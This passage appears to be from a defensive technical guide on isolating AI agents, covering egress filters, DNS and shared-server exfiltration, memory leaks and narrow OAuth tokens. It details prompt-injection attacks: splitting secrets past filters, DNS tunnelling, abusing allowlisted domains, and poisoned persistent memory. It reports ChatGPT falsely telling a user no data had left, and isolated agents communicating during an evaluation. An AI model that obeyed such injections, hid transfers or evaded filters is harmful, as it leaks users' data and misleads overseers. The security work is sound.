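A proxy that filters by destination would let the script send A's address to the courier but not to an unknown website. A proxy that filters by content, known as data loss prevention, would search the request for anything resembling an address or a password. Neither check is enough for the retailer, because the content filter can't block all addresses when the courier needs them, and the destination filter doesn't distinguish B's address from A's when B's session sends one.

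*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of filter with instructions to the model. The eBay researchers built an agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and put a secret in its context. The user asked for a summary of a web page whose title, description, body or link text contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to an attacker's server.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%). In 95% of those, its reply to the user looked harmless, so a monitor that checked only replies would have missed nearly all of them. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted that server.

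Lan and colleagues then tested defences against one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to obey only the user, never web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both the instruction and the tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
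| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
| Blocking of suspicious-looking addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist stopped every attempt without relying on the model's judgement. But this result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was clearly outside the list. They acknowledge that a real attacker could use a hijacked legitimate site or a redirect. The filter for suspicious addresses had an even easier test. It blocked any address whose path contained the word "collect", as the address in the researchers' sample attack did, but a real attacker could choose a less suspicious word.

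The results for the two content filters are hard to interpret. Lan and colleagues suggest that the keyword filter triggered in only 23.3% of runs because the model sometimes reformatted the secret. If so, the reformatted secrets should have got past the filter, yet none did. They also suggest that the model avoided random-looking values while the other filter was active. In describing that filter, they don't mention telling the model about it, so something else may have suppressed the attempts.

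The filter's formula gives a better idea of what it would catch. It calculates the Shannon entropy of each value in a web address, a measure of how varied its characters are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the fraction of the value's characters that are $i$. The filter blocks values longer than ten characters with an entropy above 4 bits. Lan and colleagues report that real keys typically have between 4.5 and 5.5 bits. The sample key in their paper, SECRET_API_KEY_12345, has only about 3.85 bits, so the filter would let it through.

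Splitting the secret makes it much harder to catch. A four-character fragment such as "SECR" can't score above 2 bits, is too short for the filter to examine, and contains none of the keyword filter's patterns. An attacker can reassemble the fragments after they arrive. A filter that examines one request at a time has no record of the earlier fragments, so each one looks harmless.

In half of the 480 runs, the hidden instruction told the agent to split the secret into four fragments. The first request contained recognisable secret data in 26% of these runs, compared with 97% when the agent sent the secret whole. Splitting also made the attack less reliable. Averaged across the paper's results, something reached the attacker in 77% of split runs, compared with 99% of the others. Lan and colleagues don't report how often all four fragments arrived.

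They recommend comparing requests with each other and limiting how many a session can make, but tested neither. If a service runs many sessions, the proxy would also need to compare traffic between them, because an attacker could collect one fragment from each.

These leak rates are probably higher than a deployed agent's, since the researchers used a small model with almost no protective instructions and placed the secret directly in front of it. They expect stronger models to be no safer, because they follow instructions more reliably, including an attacker's. Anthropic's results suggest otherwise, at least for hidden instructions. Anthropic reports that, on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, about 0.1% of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded. When attackers had 100 attempts and adapted them to the model's responses, they succeeded between 5% and 6%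 of the time.

### When the user passes on the attack

That resistance depends on the model distinguishing the user's wishes from somebody else's. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested an attack delivered unknowingly by the user, emailing an employee a prompt and persuading them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup instructions but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 runs.

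The 24 successes all came from one prompt that had already fooled someone, so they don't measure how often such attacks work in general. The model's own defences were little use here because they are designed to detect actions that depart from what the user wants, and the user had typed the instructions. Anthropic points out that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. It concludes that only limits in the environment would have stopped the attack, namely an egress control that blocks the upload whatever the reason for it and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach.

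After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat service. Somebody then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack and could have picked up the instructions from the discussion. The staff added a distinctive string of text to the thread so that they would notice if one did.

### Name lookups when direct connections are blocked

Egress controls have to cover every route out of the sandbox, including supporting services such as DNS. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that code in ChatGPT's runtime could send data out through DNS lookups. Attempts to connect to outside servers failed, consistent with OpenAI's description of the runtime as unable to make direct outbound requests.

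A DNS lookup passes through a chain of servers until it reaches the one responsible for the domain name. Whoever runs that server can read the name, so a name containing someone's data delivers that data to them. The answers return along the same chain, and researchers at the security company Check Point used them to send commands into the runtime, where ChatGPT's usual safety checks didn't apply.

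In a demonstration, the researchers built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the researchers' server received the patient's name and ChatGPT's medical assessment. The user saw no warning. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it hadn't.

According to Check Point, the model operated as though the runtime couldn't send data out, so it didn't recognise what it was doing as a transfer. Both safeguards, the blocked network and the model's caution, therefore failed together.

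A DNS channel is slow, but the attacker didn't need to send whole documents through it, because the model could read a long file and send only the diagnosis. Since an agent can select the valuable information, it makes a slow channel more dangerous than a simple program that copies files would.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. Check Point doesn't describe the fix. In general, an operator can close this route by removing DNS access from the sandbox and having the proxy look up only permitted names. A proxy that looked up every name before checking the allowlist would still leak data, because the attacker's server would receive the name before the proxy refused the connection.

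### An approved domain with many accounts behind it

Claude Cowork's allowlist included the address of Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could use that address to steal files. A malicious file in the folder that the user had shared with Cowork contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

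When an operator adds a domain to an allowlist, the agent can use every function available there, including uploading files to a stranger's account. Anthropic had assumed that an approved domain was a safe place to send data, but it now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant". A retailer that approves a general file-storage service, for example, also approves uploads to any account on that service, including one that a dishonest customer has opened.

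The fix was a second proxy, inside Cowork's virtual machine, that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy forwards only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued to that machine for the session, so it rejects an upload that uses the attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere.

Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, and a request's origin is certain only inside the machine. But the proxy therefore runs in the same machine as the code it has to restrain. Anthropic says that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if an agent gained full control of the machine. Both sit outside the machine's kernel, so the proxy inside the machine would presumably fail.

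Checking the token prevents uploads to other people's accounts, but it may not stop a session from leaving a file in the user's own account, where a later session could find it.

### A package server that containers could write to

ChatGPT had a shared package server like the one in the retailer example. Check Point Research published the details on 8 September 2026 in *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, by Alexey Bukhteyev.

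ChatGPT's containers couldn't connect to each other or directly to the internet. They installed software from an internal package server running Artifactory, which also let them attach notes, called properties, to the stored packages. Bukhteyev wrote a property from one account's container and read it from another account's container moments later. Larger data had to go in several pieces. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes Check Point's comparison of the server to a "shared clipboard" between containers.

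The attacker still had to get the victim's session to use the clipboard. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to do this: a malicious prompt the victim pastes in, a shared conversation, or a custom GPT with the instruction in its configuration. When the victim then sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, fetched the attacker's task from the package server, read email from the victim's connected Gmail account and left the result on the server for the attacker's session to collect.

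The attacker needed neither the victim's password nor an outside server. Data passed between two customers without crossing the boundary to the internet, so a filter at that boundary would not have stopped it. The data the attacker could take depended on what the victim had connected to ChatGPT.

Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026), a Japanese account of the research, reports that a label reading "Talked to Gmail" appeared with the answer, which gave the victim a small clue, but only after ChatGPT had read the mail. ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires the user's approval before a connected app acts, might have given the victim a chance to refuse, but it wouldn't have closed the channel between the containers.

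The design apparently assumed that the package server only delivered software, but the server also accepted data from any container and let all the others read it. OpenAI has since decommissioned the server, and the channel no longer worked when Check Point finished its report. Check Point warns that other AI platforms may have the same weakness. The company sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to publicize such risks, but the warning is plausible because sharing a package server saves time and storage.

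Other operators can keep the service but stop tenants from passing data through it, either by giving each tenant a separate copy of the server or by configuring the proxy to forward downloads and block writes. They can also repeat Bukhteyev's test on every service in the allowlist by leaving a harmless marker from one customer's session and looking for it from another's.

Even a server that only allows downloads may be vulnerable to the same timing attack as shared snapshots. If it caches the packages it fetches, a fast download suggests that another session recently installed the same package.

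### Covert channels and shared caches

Computer scientists recognised this kind of problem long before AI agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how a customer who gives private data to someone else's program can stop it from passing that data to anyone else. He found that the program could leak the data in more ways than one might expect.

Lampson divided the channels through which a program can leak information into three kinds. Storage channels are places, such as files, that the program can write to and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels carry information that the program is supposed to send, such as a bill, but the program can hide extra information in the amount. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For instance, a program can alternate between heavy and light work while another program on the same computer measures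 how fast its own work runs and reads the slow and fast periods as ones and zeros.

By Lampson's definitions, the notes on the package server were a storage channel because they existed to hold text, although Check Point calls this cross-account channel covert and users couldn't see it. The DNS flaw resembled his example of the bill, because the runtime had a legitimate reason to send domain names and the attacker hid data in them. Both used ordinary features that a review of the runtime's permitted services could have found, whereas a covert channel in Lampson's sense may not appear on any list of services.

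Lampson also proposed a rule that would have helped with the package server. If a confined program calls an untrusted program, the operator must confine that program too. The rule applies to every service the agent's code can reach, directly or through another service. An operator who isolates the agent's container but connects it to an unrestricted shared server breaks the rule.

Agents can also find such routes without an outside attacker. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with each other during a security evaluation, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

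The server that runs the model can also create a covert channel. It has to process the whole prompt before the model produces its first word. Many prompts start with the same text, such as the retailer's standing instructions, so servers often cache the intermediate results and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, which lets the reply start sooner.

If customers share this cache, the time to the first word can reveal what somebody else has sent. Suppose the retailer's harness builds prompts from a fixed template, with the customer's address near the beginning. An attacker who knows the template and can send prompts to the same server could try different addresses. As with shared snapshots, a faster response would suggest a correct guess.

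The attack has practical limits. The server reuses saved results only up to the point where the two prompts first differ, so the attacker has to guess all the text before the detail they want. Network delays make the timing harder to measure, and the server eventually discards old results. The attack works best on short details in predictable text, such as which of a few medical conditions a form mentions.

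An egress proxy is unlikely to help, because the attacker sends ordinary requests to a server that both customers are allowed to use, and no request contains the victim's data. The provider has to change the cache. It can keep a separate cache for each tenant, which means processing common text again for every customer, or it can share only the results for text that contains no customer data. The retailer could also move customers' details to the end of the template, so that its standing instructions stay reusable and everything after them stays in the customer's own cache.

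Some applications also save complete answers and reuse them when a new question is similar enough to an old one. A shared cache of this kind can leak data even when nobody is attacking it or measuring response times. If A asks "Where is my parcel?" and B later asks the same thing, the application might send B the answer it saved for A, including A's address. To prevent this, the harness has to include the customer's identity in the lookup or save only answers that are the same for everyone, such as the retailer's opening hours.

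## Separating memory and files that outlive a session

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next. If the retailer's support agent can refer in March to the laptop that customer A received damaged in January, the harness must have saved some text in January and put it back into the model's context in March. That saved text is the agent's memory. Deleting a session's sandbox doesn't remove it, and network controls don't block its transfer, because the harness itself carries the text between sessions.

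### How an agent saves and finds memories

Some harnesses give the model a tool for saving notes when something seems worth keeping. Others have a model summarise each conversation when it ends. The notes can hold facts, preferences, or whole solutions to past tasks, such as a working database query. After A's session, the memory store might contain the earlier note about A's move and the neighbour.

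To make the note easy to find, the harness usually converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things have similar embeddings. The harness stores the embedding with the text and, ideally, the owner, session and date. Many systems later merge related notes or rewrite several as one general lesson, a step called consolidation.

When B writes that a parcel hasn't arrived, the harness converts the message into an embedding $q$ and compares it with the embedding $m$ of each note. A common measure is cosine similarity:

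$$\mathrm{sim}(q,m)=\frac{q\cdot m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

The harness then adds the $k$ notes with the highest scores to the model's context. In many agents this happens automatically, without a request from B or the model. The formula compares only meaning. A's note and B's question are both about parcels and front doors, so A's note gets a high score even though it belongs to somebody else.

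Some memory reaches the agent without a search. A harness may load a profile or a file of standing instructions at the start of every session, or keep notes in a folder for the agent to look through. Any file that a later session can read carries the same risk as a note in a database.

### Filtering by owner before the search

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, write the rule for separating users as a condition on the retrieval function $R$. For every query $q$ and every requesting user $\pi$,

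$$R(q,\pi,M_t)\subseteq\{m\in M_t:\pi\in\mathrm{scope}(m)\}$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory at time $t$, and $\mathrm{scope}(m)$ is the set of users who may currently read the entry $m$. The search may return only entries that B is allowed to read, whatever B asks.

Suppose the retailer holds 100,000 notes and the harness retrieves the best three. Missed deliveries are a common complaint, so the three best matches for B's complaint are probably all other customers' notes. If the harness limits the search to B's notes, it finds the best three of those and never searches A's. If it searches everything and then discards other customers' notes, A's note still doesn't reach the model, but B may get no memories because all three results were other customers' notes. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a memory system that takes the safer approach of first selecting the entries available to a particular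 pair of user and agent, then ranking only those.

Lin and colleagues summarise a study of this fault, MemLeak, by Mudgal and colleagues (2026). MemLeak traced leaks between users to pooled retrieval, in which one search covers everyone's entries. In its experiments with synthetic users, dividing the store, filtering on ownership, or checking the owner of each result before the model read it could block the leak. A late check can therefore protect secrecy as well as an early one, but the early filter is the better default because it keeps B's memory useful and doesn't rely on every later piece of code to run the check.

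A much weaker approach is to let the model read A's note and instruct it not to reveal other customers' details. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, explain why this can't guarantee that the details stay private. The instruction and the note reach the model in a single stream of text, and nothing in that stream proves where each part came from. If the model judges authority from wording, misleading text can fool it. Bhattarai and Vu claim only that training and instructions can't rule out failure, not that every such agent will fail. The model can also fail without any attack, as the earlier refund test showed.

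For the owner filter to work reliably, the harness should take B's identity from the login and add it to the search. If the model supplies the customer number when it calls the memory tool, a hidden instruction or a mistake can open A's memory instead.

Commercial systems separate one user's memories from another's. *Isolated but Exposed*, a review by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), reports that ChatGPT and Claude tie memories to an account. Mem0, a memory service for agents, keeps all users' entries in the same physical storage and separates them with filters on user, agent, session and application. Account boundaries protect users from each other, but the operator also has to filter by session or project to keep a single user's sessions apart.

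A filter can also cover less than the operator thinks. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a shared memory service with 164 probes for entries outside the permitted scope and 28 for entries inside it. Semantic search leaked entries on 43.9% of the forbidden probes and missed 14.3% of the permitted ones. Fetching an entry by its ID with the tenant's key worked in all 164 forbidden cases, presumably because the key covered everything the tenant owned. In a separate test, none of 80 probes crossed from one group of agents to another. The operator therefore has to test every way of reading the store and every boundary within it.

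Consolidation makes ownership even less clear. If the harness merges A's note with B's into a general lesson about deliveries, the lesson has no obvious owner. Lin and colleagues' rule covers only searches that return individual entries, and they call for a separate check before the system releases a summary. The cautious choice is to show a merged note only to people who are allowed to read all of its source notes.

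### Harmless notes that cause wrong answers

Some operators share memory on purpose, so that the agent can use what it learned from one colleague to help another. Bhattarai and Vu describe an agent that learns a researcher's preferred methods, saves them in a playbook for the whole group, and later reveals the direction of that researcher's unpublished work to someone who asks what the group is doing.

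Shared notes can also do damage even when they contain no secrets. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent applies one user's habits to another. In one example, a user tells the agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this, and when a different user asks how many patients there were last year, it counts those from the past 12 months instead of the calendar year.

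The researchers tested two agents with different kinds of shared memory, both using GPT-4o. EHRAgent writes code to query hospital databases. It saves each question with some background knowledge and the code that answered it, then reuses these records as examples. The researchers ran it on two medical datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU. The other agent worked in a simulated Slack workspace and could see every user's full conversation history.

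The researchers wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for the user who introduced them. For each convention, they chose up to three related tasks that the agent completed correctly without it in memory, then ran each task three times with it in memory. The contamination rate is the share of these runs in which the saved convention changed the result.

They then repeated the test, but had a language model rewrite each interaction before the agent saved it. The model removed personal preferences and local rules, and saved nothing if it couldn't separate them from the useful content.

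| What the saved convention changed | MIMIC-III, before and after cleaning | eICU, before and after cleaning | Slack, before and after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a term | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| How the agent processed results, such as rounding | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| The steps the agent followed | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All conventions | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

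Cleaning nearly solved the problem in Slack, where the memory was only conversation. It worked less well for EHRAgent because the rewriter changed the description of a convention but not the saved code. If a user had asked for rounded costs, the rewriter removed the request but left the rounding function, and the agent copied it. Conventions about the order of steps are harder to find and delete than a rounding function because they shape the whole program, and cleaning barely helped with them on MIMIC-III.

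Users would often have had no way of noticing these failures, because most were wrong answers rather than missing ones. On eICU, 98% of the failures before cleaning were wrong answers. On MIMIC-III, the share was 59%, because its more complicated database made altered code more likely to crash.

The rates don't show how often this happens in a real office, because Yang and colleagues designed the conventions to cause errors and paired them with tasks the conventions were likely to affect. The comparison between text and code is more useful. If the retailer's agent saves database queries, a business customer who wants totals without tax could change what the next customer sees, and deleting the business customer's name from the saved query wouldn't prevent it.

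### Instructions that act in a later session

An attacker can deliberately exploit memory through a stored prompt injection. The agent reads a hidden instruction in one session, saves it in some form, and follows it in a later one, even if the attacker is no longer active. For example, if A's complaint arrives with a doctored PDF, the agent might save a "delivery rule" from it that sends details of later orders to an outside address.

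Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, divide the attack into four stages. The malicious content enters the system (injection), the agent saves something derived from it (persistence), a later session loads it (incorporation), and it changes what the agent does (activation). Out of $N$ attempts, let $N_W$ be the number that the agent saves, $N_I$ the number that also reach a later context, and $N_A$ the number that also achieve the attacker's aim. The overall success rate is then

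$$\frac{N_A}{N}=\frac{N_W}{N}\times\frac{N_I}{N_W}\times\frac{N_A}{N_I}$$

Their benchmark has 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance. In each case, an agent receives the malicious content and may save it. The researchers then end the session, discard the conversation, and start a new session with only the saved state and an ordinary request.

Across five models, an average of 41.9% of attacks succeeded. Agents saved the malicious content in 77.4% of attempts, later sessions loaded 86.3% of what was saved, and 64.6% of what they loaded took effect. Models stopped the attack at different stages. In the shopping cases, GLM-5.1 saved only 37.0% of the malicious content but acted on all of it once a later session loaded it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, saved 96.3% but acted on only 39.6%. A test that checks only whether a model refuses to save malicious text would miss whether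 it acts on that text after loading it.

False facts were the most effective payload, succeeding 73.6% of the time. Attempts to change the agent's actions succeeded 35.5% of the time, and attempts to change its preferences 6.8%. The figure for actions probably matters most for leaks between sessions, since an attacker who wants data has to make the agent send it somewhere.

The type of memory also made a large difference. Later sessions loaded 100% of the malicious content in memory that the harness always includes, but about half of what the agent had to search for. An operator who can't protect all memory equally should start with the files that every session loads.

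Xie and colleagues also tested four open-source detectors of harmful prompts. They caught 0% to 14.8% of attacks when the content first arrived, and 0.4% to 36.2% when it came back in the later session. A saved instruction can look like an ordinary note at both points.

Separating memory by customer stops customer A's doctored PDF from affecting customer B, as long as the agent saves its notes on the PDF to A's memory. It doesn't help if B's own session reads the attacker's web page and saves a note about it. That note belongs to B, so the owner filter lets it through every time.

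### Private memory leaving through a tool

Per-user isolation also doesn't control where the agent sends a memory after properly retrieving it. For example, a medical assistant booking an appointment may include the patient's conditions in its request to the booking service. Gao and colleagues built an attack called SPORE to test whether a malicious tool could exploit this to collect a person's private memory.

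In the threat model, the victim's agent already has the attacker's tool connected, perhaps because a developer chose it from a public marketplace. The agent retrieves memories automatically and can put them into the arguments of a tool call. The attacker can't read the memory store or change the model. Each simulated victim had 200 records, taken from either medical conversations or everyday ones.

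In tests on the medical records with GPT-5-mini, SPORE extracted 80.0% of the records when the attacker had unlimited triggers, meaning user requests that call the malicious tool. With only 20 triggers, it extracted 47.0% if the user kept talking to the agent in the same session after each one. In a harder set-up, the user triggered the tool once and then opened new sessions. SPORE still extracted 76.5% over 200 further everyday questions because the attack persisted in long-term memory. The rate dropped to 42.0% when those questions, which had been ones that suited the attack, were replaced with questions that had little in common with the planted text.

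These results show that isolating each user's memory is not enough to keep it private. The isolation worked throughout, and no user could search another's records. In terms of the permission graph from the first section, the agent had permission to show A's memory to A but not to the tool's owner, and nothing enforced that restriction.

The percentages are less certain because the tests used a local agent with small memory stores and models that are no longer the strongest. The attack was also easy to notice in some settings. With unlimited triggers, GPT-5-mini properly answered only 61.5% of the user's requests, which might well lead the user to disconnect something. On two commercial agent platforms, Dify and Coze, extraction rates ranged from 29.5% to 67.5%, again with test data.

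Telling the model never to transmit private data reduced extraction from 80.0% to 32.5%, and having a second model filter the tool's replies instead reduced it to 54.0%. Neither guarantees that private data won't leak. Gao and colleagues recommend, but didn't test, sorting memories by sensitivity, giving each tool access only to the kinds it needs, and enforcing those limits outside the model. The courier's tool could then receive A's address but not the reason A moved. Enforcing that after the model has read both requires the system to track labelled data from memory into each tool call, which a later section covers.

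Loading fewer records per search also reduces the exposure. Extraction rose from about 60% when the agent loaded two records per search to 90.5% when it loaded six. An agent that loads fewer records will sometimes miss one it needs, so the operator has to decide how many misses to accept.

### What the defences cost an agent that has to remember

Separate stores are the simplest defence, and the retailer should start there, but they prevent the agent from learning from other customers. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that sharing experience between users improved results over using each user's own memory alone, particularly when that user had no relevant experience. But larger shared pools and wider access to other people's preferences didn't necessarily help. A possible compromise is to share general guidance, such as how to file a courier claim, and keep everything about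 a particular customer private. Yang and colleagues' results are a reason to write the shared guidance afresh instead of copying it from a customer's session.

Recording provenance means storing with each entry who wrote it, in which session and from what source. This lets the harness apply the owner filter and an investigator find every note that came from a malicious page. The record has to survive consolidation, which often destroys it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a benchmark in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but lost the limits on its use. Storing a label for each memory's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

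Tracing provenance adds delay. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the service traced all 50 test chains of four steps back correctly, but each step typically took 291 milliseconds, or a little over a second per chain. This delay seems acceptable because the harness doesn't have to trace the chain for every reply. A policy that trusts outside sources less can have a more serious drawback, because it also excludes true information. Lin and colleagues cite work in which stronger penalties for untrusted sources restored accuracy but could exclude legitimate evidence.

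Expiry limits how long a leaked or malicious note can do harm, but it also deletes facts that customers expect the agent to retain, such as an allergy mentioned two years ago. Deletion can help when facts change. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which earlier facts were reversed. Agents that only added to their memory then did worse than agents with no memory, while agents that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate.

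Deletion is harder when the agent has derived other notes from the one being deleted. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that makes every memory derived from a deleted source unreadable. When it wrote one summary for each session, forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and its score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8%, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. An operator who expects deletion requests should therefore have each note cover only a few turns.

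Reviewing notes before the agent saves them could stop both careless and malicious ones. A person can review a short list of standing rules, but not notes from thousands of support conversations a day, and reviewers would probably tire of it, as Claude Code's users tired of approving requests. A model can review far more, but it has to read the attacker's text, which could manipulate it. If it rejects every doubtful note, the agent also loses useful ones. The retailer could reserve human review for the files that every session loads and for guidance it shares between customers.

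Audits help when these measures fail. Shah and Kathrotia, at Google, propose that the harness write a record whenever information moves between the model's context, the session history, stored memory and the outside world. For a memory write, the record includes the source passages, the writer, the trust labels and the result of any check. For a consolidation, it lists the entries combined and any that the new entry replaces. When a later session loads a memory, the harness records which entry it loaded and why it allowed the load. The agent can't write to the log, and each record contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous one so later changes can be detected.

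With such records, the retailer could trace an address in B's chat back to the note that contained it and then to A's session. An ordinary log of tool calls may show only that the agent replied to B.

Shah and Kathrotia tested a prototype on 120 harmless runs and 120 runs with deliberate faults, including lost provenance and reused approvals. The full records exposed 98.3% of the faults without a false alarm, while a log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7%. The full records also showed the exact step that caused the failure in 98.3% of the faulty runs, but this fell to 48.3% without the links between sources and results. The same researchers designed the faults and the records meant to reveal them, so results in a live system would probably be worse.

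With the basic records, a memory write took only about 15 microseconds longer and needed about 500 bytes. Judging how much authority a note deserves takes an extra model call, which an attacker can try to influence. In web and office work, there is rarely an automatic way to check whether a note is true. Privacy is the larger problem, because the operator has to keep the conversation behind each memory for as long as the memory exists.

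## Issuing narrow, short-lived API credentials

An owner filter on the memory store doesn't limit what an agent can look up elsewhere. In the retailer example, the agent opened customer A's order when customer B mistyped an order number, because the agent's credential covered every customer. The retailer can prevent this by giving each session its own short-lived credential that works only for the logged-in customer's record.

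### What an access token contains

A credential of this kind is usually an access token, a piece of data that a program attaches to each request to prove what it may do. An authorization server, which handles logins and permissions, issues the token. The service that receives it, such as the retailer's order database, checks it before answering. Many tokens are short lists of named fields, which the authorization server typically signs so that the service can detect any change.

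| Field | What it records | Value in A's session |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | The user for whom the agent acts | Customer A |
| `act` (actor) | The program acting for the user | The support agent |
| `scope` | The permitted operations | Read orders |
| `aud` (audience) | The service that should accept the token | The order database |
| `exp` (expiry) | The time when the token stops working | 14:10 |

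The scope in this example doesn't specify whose orders the agent may read, so the database must also check the token's subject and return only A's orders. If the database checks the scope but ignores the subject, the agent can use the token to read every order in the system.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., 2020) defines the actor field and describes two ways for a program to act for someone: impersonation, in which the database can't distinguish the agent from A, and delegation, in which the token identifies both. Delegation suits the retailer better because the database can give the agent fewer permissions than A has on the website, and its logs show which requests came from the agent.

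Agents also pass work to other agents, and the actor field can hold the whole chain. But a service that follows the standard must consider only the current actor when it decides on access, so it can't refuse a request because it distrusts an agent earlier in the chain. Services may also record agents differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal from April, points out that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token.

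### From the user's consent to revocation

OAuth, the usual standard for issuing access tokens, lets a program use somebody's account without receiving the password. The harness sends A's browser to the authorization server, where A logs in and sees which permissions the agent requests. If A agrees, the server sends the browser back with a code, which the harness exchanges for a token.

This first token may allow everything that A can do on the website, so the harness shouldn't give it to the agent's tools. Under the standard by Jones and colleagues (RFC 8693), the harness can send A's token back to the authorization server and request a narrower one. The request includes a second token that identifies the agent, and it specifies which service and actions the new token should cover. The server checks both tokens and issues a new one. In one of the standard's examples, the new token expires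 after 60 seconds.

The harness should request access to one service at a time, because a request that lists several operations and several services covers every operation at every service. For example, an agent might need to read from the order database and write to the courier's system. If the harness requests both in one token, it also requests permission to write to the order database.

The authorization server should verify which program is making the request, because otherwise anyone who stole one token could exchange it for other tokens. A token can also name in advance the program that may act for the party it represents.

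Binding a token to one service (RFC 8707) prevents its use elsewhere. The harness identifies the service in its request, the authorization server writes that service into the token's audience field, and every other service should reject the token. den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* illustrates the danger with a customer who searches the web for a travel-planning tool and lands on a page that looks genuine. A fake tool could direct the customer's agent to a real company's login page and collect the resulting token. If the real company doesn't check the audience field, the attacker could then use the token there.

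Scopes are often too coarse to limit access to a single customer or transaction. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023, RFC 9396) gives the example of permission to transfer 45 euros to one merchant, which a plain scope doesn't express. The standard adds a structured description of the permission, with fields for the actions, the kind of data, the location and the identifier of a single resource. The retailer's harness could request the action "read" on the record with A's customer number.

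Lodderstedt and colleagues require the authorization server to reject a permission description that contains an unknown field, so a misspelt restriction causes an error instead of a token with broader access. The harness can also request fewer permissions than the user approved without changing the approval. For example, user A could approve the whole support conversation once, and the harness could request a token with narrower access for each step.

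The harness should revoke a session's tokens when the session ends, but revocation doesn't always end access. The exchange doesn't tightly link the new token to the old one, so revoking A's original token may leave the agent's token working. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will also accept a revoked token until it expires. A short lifetime limits the damage in both cases. If a ten-minute token leaks at a random moment in its lifetime, whoever finds it has about five minutes on average to use it.

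A refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens, needs more protection because it can last much longer. Authorization servers typically don't issue one in a token exchange. That suits a support conversation, since the agent has no reason to return to A's record after A leaves.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and outside programs. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the current version on 28 July and reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. The MCP specification sets out its rules on tokens in *Authorization* (2026) and *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

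| Measure | Status in the July 2026 version |
|---|---|
| Authorization as a whole | Optional |
| Agent's software identifies the target service (RFC 8707) | Required where authorization applies |
| Tool server checks that the token was meant for it | Required where authorization applies |
| Tool server passes the agent's token on to another service | Forbidden |
| Short-lived access tokens | Recommended, without a set lifetime |
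| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Not among the listed standards |
| Detailed permissions (RFC 9396) | Not among the listed standards |

The protocol is therefore fairly strict about where a token works but much less strict about what it permits. A retailer could follow every mandatory rule and still use a token that gives access to all customers' orders and doesn't identify the agent. The retailer can add token exchange and detailed permissions itself if its authorization server supports them.

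Binding a token to one service also requires support from the authorization server. The agent's software must include a parameter identifying the target service in every request, whether or not the server supports it. WorkOS (2026), a vendor, says both this parameter and the audience check are still widely omitted, although the parameter has been mandatory since June 2025.

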